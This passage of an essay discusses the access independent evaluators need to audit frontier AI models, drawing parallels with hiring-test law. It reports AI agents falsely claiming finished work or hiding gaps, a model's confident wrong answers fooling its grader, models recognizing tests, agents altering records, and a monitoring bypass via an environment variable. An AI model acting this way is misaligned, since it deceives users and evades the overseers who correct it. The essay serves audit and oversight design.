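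| Failure in the hiring record | Information that exposes it | Access an AI evaluator needs (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Albemarle used its tests for jobs that its consultant had not studied | List of jobs and a job analysis | Proof that the tested version and settings match the deployed ones |
| Nobody knew what Albemarle's supervisors had judged | Instructions to the raters | Raw results and grading rules |
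| Connecticut's promotion totals hid an unequal examination (*Teal*) | Results for each step | Separate tests of the model and its safeguards |
| Crystal's personality scores changed with the file format | Scores for altered inputs | All inputs, including instructions, tools and filters |
| HireVue apparently validated its games on people whose data had shaped the scoring | The development sample | Training data and reward signals, including overlap with test material |
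| Applicants can guess what a personality test rewards | How test takers chose their answers | Reasoning and internals, where a model may behave differently under test |
| New York employers paid for bias audits and did not post them | The unposted reports | Unfavorable results and a list of every test run |
| Auditors could pick favorable rows of data | The full data set | Tests and samples that the evaluator chooses |
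| Pymetrics and its auditors agreed not to examine combinations of race and sex | The agreed scope | A scope that the audited company does not set |
| Workday kept its bias tests under legal privilege | Test data and results | Required test records kept apart from legal advice |
| HireVue called the one assessment in its audit "representative" | The full audit report | A report that states what access the evaluator had |

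The case for access to graders' instructions is among the stronger inferences from hiring law, because those instructions matter for the same reason whether graders are rating mill workers or a chatbot's answers. The inference is weakest for access to a model's internals, since nobody in the hiring record inspected anything like a model's activations.

### The system that people use

An evaluator's results describe the version and settings she tested, and the developer may change either before release. A developer could record the settings along with a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. An inspector could later compare this record with the model on the developer's servers. If the two differ, the developer is in effect borrowing a study of a different version and should have to justify doing so.

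A model's settings include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools the model can use, its permissions, and any filters. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an evaluator who has read the system prompt can better judge whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction to refuse. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists version and configuration records among the evidence that developers hold and verifiers should be able to see.

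When a METR employee attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR found that changing a single environment variable (a value that programs read from their surroundings) made an AI agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the monitoring skipped it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's view that the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

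Evaluators need to test the model and its safeguards separately because a good overall result can depend entirely on one of them. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. Users then get a harmful answer to 1% of such requests. An evaluator who tests only the whole system will measure that 1%, but anyone who gets around the filter will get harmful answers 20% of the time. Evaluators also need to test the two together, because the filter may be worst at catching the harmful answers this model tends to give.

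A high coverage figure for a safeguard can mislead because it may describe only one category of activity. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Grading rules and training

A developer can change a result substantially by changing what counts as a failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the records of each run to see which files they had opened. Even under a lenient standard, which gave a model credit for a file if it saw a single line unique to that file, the models missed at least one file in 68% of runs.

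The researchers then checked what the models told the user. In 100 runs, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review 8 times, and Claude Opus 5 did so 36 times. Grok-4.6 also left the gap unmentioned in another 54 runs, which Opus 5 never did. Grok-4.6 looks much more honest if only explicit false claims count, but counting misleading silence as well raises its rate to 62% and leaves Opus 5's at 36%. A reader who sees a percentage without the grading rule cannot tell whether it includes misleading silence.

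Training records can help explain why a model behaves as it does. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, software scores a model's attempts, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Anthropic found a case in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. A model rewarded for this may learn to claim success whether or not it has succeeded. Anthropic also disclosed that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on a model's private working notes in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. An evaluator could not have confirmed either problem from the finished model's answers.

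An auditor may also need versions of the model that the developer saved during training. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. If later training stops a model from mentioning tests but leaves it just as aware of them, the final version will look better than it is.

An evaluator has to search the training data for her test questions to find out whether a model has already seen them. But a search on the developer's computers could reveal the questions to the developer. She could search for only a sample of the questions and then retire that sample, or use a system that hides her searches.

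### When to ask for internals

An evaluator needs access to a model's internals when she is checking a claim about its behavior outside the test and the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. She should first ask whether a more realistic test would be enough. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", but a different behavioral test revealed it when the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

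Auditors have the strongest case for access to a model's internals when the developer's own claim depends on those internals. Good transcripts may be enough to check a claim about how often a model makes a certain mistake.

### Who chooses the tests and keeps the results

A developer that chooses the tests, the sample or the questions can avoid a bad result without falsifying anything. An evaluator should be able to design tests the developer has not seen and draw her own random sample from its records. New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a scope set by law can also be too narrow, so she needs a way to investigate unexpected findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any information they request or a specific reason for refusing. The published report could then list the refusals.

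The same paper describes limits on redaction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A company could remove material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, confidential to a third party or legally privileged, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. The exception for privileged material could still let a company withhold unfavorable findings. Workday persuaded a judge that its bias tests were privileged because lawyers had directed them, and an AI developer could try the same with its safety tests.

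A law that required testing could treat the required results as ordinary business records, so that companies could not withhold them as privileged. Lawyers could still give private advice about those records and commission further tests. But opponents in a lawsuit could also obtain the required results. A federal court ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, and AI companies may fear the same. If testing stays voluntary, a company that tests carefully takes on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids. This is a good reason to apply any such rule to every large developer.

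The evaluator's report should state which model version she tested and when, what she could see and change, which requests the developer refused, who paid, and whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The developer should also give her a list of every relevant test it ran, including those it abandoned. Otherwise it could run a test in several ways and show her only the best result.

### Checking one claim

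Suppose a developer says of its coding model, "the model rarely tells users it finished a task when it did not". An evaluator gives the model 300 tasks and finds no false report of success. If the true rate of false reports is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

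A false-report rate much above 1% would therefore be hard to reconcile with the result. At 1%, a model that handles 10,000 tasks a day would make 100 false reports. Whether that counts as "rarely" depends on the use, and the developer should state what rate does before the test.

The raw results might weaken this conclusion. The model can make a false report only about a task it did not finish. If it finished 270 of the 300 tasks and was honest about the other 30, only those 30 gave it a chance to make a false report. The upper bound for unfinished tasks is $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or about 9.5%. A user whose task has gone wrong would care more about that figure than about the 1%.

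The evaluator also needs to know that the grader could recognize a false report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that was asked to fix missing database tables. The agent added code and told the user that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. Someone who read only the agent's report, or glanced at the change, could easily have believed the tables would exist.

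The researchers checked reports like this against records of the agents' work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports from real coding sessions, or 37%. This figure includes inaccuracies other than false claims of success, so it is not an estimate of $p$. They also built an automated checker from GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. If the evaluator's grader catches only 60% of false reports, her upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

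The trials might also be unrepresentative. Suppose one-fifth of users' tasks take several hours and all 300 trials were short. The trials limit the false-report rate on short tasks to about 1% but provide no evidence about long ones. At worst, the overall rate could be

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.21$$

That worst case is very unlikely, but the evaluator cannot rule it out with the trials she has. With records of real use, she could find the kind of task her trials missed and test it. If the model made false reports on 20% of long tasks, its overall rate of false reports would be between 4% and 5%, and the developer's claim would be hard to defend.

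Finally, the model might have recognized the trials as tests. Suppose the evaluator reads its reasoning and finds that it mentioned this possibility in 240 of the 300 trials. The other 60 give an upper bound of 4.9% on how often it makes false reports. If it recognized all 300 as tests, the trials alone put no limit on how often it makes false reports elsewhere.

| What further access reveals | Access needed | 95% upper bound on false reports |
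|---|---|---|
| No problem with the trials | All of the access below | 1.0% of tasks |
| The grader misses 40% of false reports | Transcripts and grading rules | 1.7% of tasks |
| The model left only 30 tasks unfinished | Raw results | 9.5% of unfinished tasks |
| The model mentioned a possible test in 240 trials | Raw reasoning | 4.9% of tasks where it did not mention a test |
| One-fifth of real tasks are longer than any in the test | Deployment records | 21% of tasks |

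Each row changes only one assumption, but several could be wrong at once. The trials also might not be independent. If the evaluator ran 30 different tasks ten times each, she may have learned little more than she would have from 30 trials.

Access to weights and activations would mainly help auditors detect when the model recognizes a trial. The model may have recognized some of the other 60 trials with no mention of it in the output, and its activations might show which ones.

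A more direct method is to make the tests out of real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's reply, and has a new model write another. Staff count the unwanted replies to forecast how common they will be after release, and can then check the forecast against real conversations. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the new model suspected a test about as often in these replayed conversations as in real ones, unlike in traditional tests. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehavior had changed by at least half, the method predicted the new rate better than the older model's rate did, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. For a coding agent, the replay also has to reproduce the files and tools the older model was working with, which is harder than regenerating a chat reply.

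Outsiders do not have these private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, explores public conversations as a substitute. For the claim about finished tasks, an evaluator would do better to run the replay on the developer's servers, using a sample of the developer's data that she chose herself.

If the developer refused to provide deployment records, the auditor could still report that she found no false reports by the model in 300 short coding tasks, that the model may have recognized many of them as tests, and that the developer did not provide the records. This would be accurate and useful, but it would not establish that the model "rarely" makes false reports to users.

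### Secure ways to give access

Developers can provide this access without sending anyone a copy of their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them. It is a report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The report drew on 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, and Google supported it financially. The taskforce considered only closed models and did not cover access by government regulators.

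The report rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Ordinary queries and access to test results have the lowest overall risk, although queries can still help an attacker learn to bypass safeguards. The ratings are expert judgments rather than measured rates of theft or misuse. They still help distinguish fine-tuning from reading activations, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer can let an evaluator fine-tune an isolated copy that is never deployed.

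The simplest secure method is a restricted interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends requests that return only what her test needs, such as the activations from one layer. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging each session and making credentials expire automatically. The main weakness is that the evaluator must trust the interface to connect to the right model and return real values. The developer can also see her questions unless she can hide them.

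A company that will not send out its source code, internal messages or records can let auditors read them in a room on its premises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite European Central Bank inspectors, who work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In patent lawsuits, experts inspect source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away, and each visit is logged. An AI developer could provide similar rooms and company laptops. But if it also controls the evaluator's notes, it can influence what she remembers and reports, so she needs a private place to keep them or an outside lawyer to hold them.

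A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs an approved program while hiding the data inside, even from the computer's operator. It can also produce a signed record of which program ran. An evaluator could put secret test questions into an enclave, the developer could put in the model's weights, and only the agreed results would come out. Charnock and colleagues caution in their January paper on access levels that current enclave systems require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations. Enclaves also suit tests that the parties can specify in advance better than open-ended investigation.

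A vetted intermediary is a trusted expert who sees the sensitive material and reports conclusions to people who cannot. Detroit Edison offered its union this arrangement by agreeing to show its tests to an industrial psychologist. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues suggests screening evaluators and assessing their organizations' security before giving them access. Vetting is not enough if evaluators receive their own copies of the model. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The report therefore also recommends systems that prevent anyone from exporting the weights.

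A developer will probably need to combine these methods. An evaluator might run most of her tests through an interface, read incident records on site, and use an enclave for questions she wants to reuse.

### The objections

One serious objection is that a full audit could take months and require scarce specialists. But developers can easily provide many items on the list. They already have, or should have, their system prompts, grading instructions and records of the tests they ran. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audits of models cost the most and go out of date fastest, while audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, cost the least and stay current longest. An auditor could therefore repeat governance audits less often than model audits.

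The developer can also do most of the computation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which the developer runs the many tests needed to support a claim and the auditor checks far fewer. In a simpler version, an auditor could regrade a random 60 of a developer's 3,000 results. If the developer had misgraded at least 5% of them, the chance of finding no mistake would be at most $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. Sixty would be too few to check a claim about failures that make up only 1% of results, because the developer could hide all of them by misgrading that 1%. The auditor would have to regrade about 300 results for the same chance of catching a mistake.

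The risk of theft justifies withholding copies of a model's weights, but it is a weak reason to refuse nearly all other access. Grading rules and incident reports, for example, don't reveal the weights. Developers have more reason to closely control access to gradients and word probabilities.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because an evaluator can remember what she has read. Training methods and reward signals are among a company's most valuable secrets. Companies can show her samples, since most of the commercial value is in the whole collection, and require a waiting period before she joins a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out, an evaluator under such restrictions could pose less risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor. Secrecy is also a much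 less convincing reason to withhold the number of failed tests or the definition of a failure.

The objection that developers will treat the list as a form to fill in is harder to answer. An employer could supply every item the Uniform Guidelines called essential and still have a poor study, and New York's audits show that a completed calculation can mean little. A developer might likewise meet every requirement with thousands of pages that don't support its claim.

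One way to test an audit is to plant problems and see whether the auditor finds them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models with hidden flaws, using queries alone. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files their models reviewed. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of models that had covered every file. A third party could plant faults in a copy of a frontier model and publish how many an evaluator's methods caught. This test would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, though its result would still depend on whether the planted faults resembled real ones.

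Developers can also correctly point out that some audits don't need access to a model's internals. Access to hidden layers added little to the fairness audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated, and neither of the studies of false work reports needed weights. Evaluators who demand activations for every claim would waste money and strengthen the case against access. They should be able to explain what they expect the internals to show that transcripts and better tests would not.

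### Where the comparison with hiring fails

An employer can compare test scores with job performance because it sees how the people it hires perform. Evaluators have no such record for the worst harms from AI. A model may never have helped anyone make a biological weapon, and researchers cannot wait for attacks to find out whether their test predicts them. Running more trials has limited value, since even millions without a failure would be weak evidence of safety unless they resembled the situations in which the failure occurs.

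Evaluators measure something earlier in the chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a model can explain a difficult laboratory step. This resembles a construct validity study, but the Guidelines also called for evidence that the trait being measured improved job performance. No amount of access can supply the equivalent evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened, so evaluators have to rely on arguments about how the harm would occur and on separate tests of the safeguards at each stage.

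A paper test also can't react to being examined. The Wonderlic had the same questions whether a judge, a psychologist or an applicant was reading it. An applicant might fake an answer, but an expert could still inspect the test separately. A frontier model is both the test-taker and the thing being inspected. It may respond to the evaluator's apparent purpose, and an AI agent may even alter the records the evaluator relies on, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. Experience with hiring tests therefore offers little guidance on how much to trust a model's own account of its behavior.

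No general law makes developers justify a frontier model the way Title VII makes employers justify a test with an adverse impact. The EU's rules and some state laws require risk assessments, published plans or outside checks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. That comes closer to a mandatory audit, but a company can meet its duty to have a framework without showing that a particular model is safe enough to release.

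Much of the deeper access still depends on companies' consent. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei has promised that this access will be ongoing. These commitments could provide much of what the table lists, but they are voluntary, and a company can narrow or withdraw them.

Title VII also sets out what an employer has to prove in court. Lawyers have argued for decades about what "job related" and "business necessity" mean, but the terms establish what a validity study should try to show. An evaluator with all the access in the table could find out whether many of a developer's claims are true, but no general legal standard specifies how safe the model has to be.
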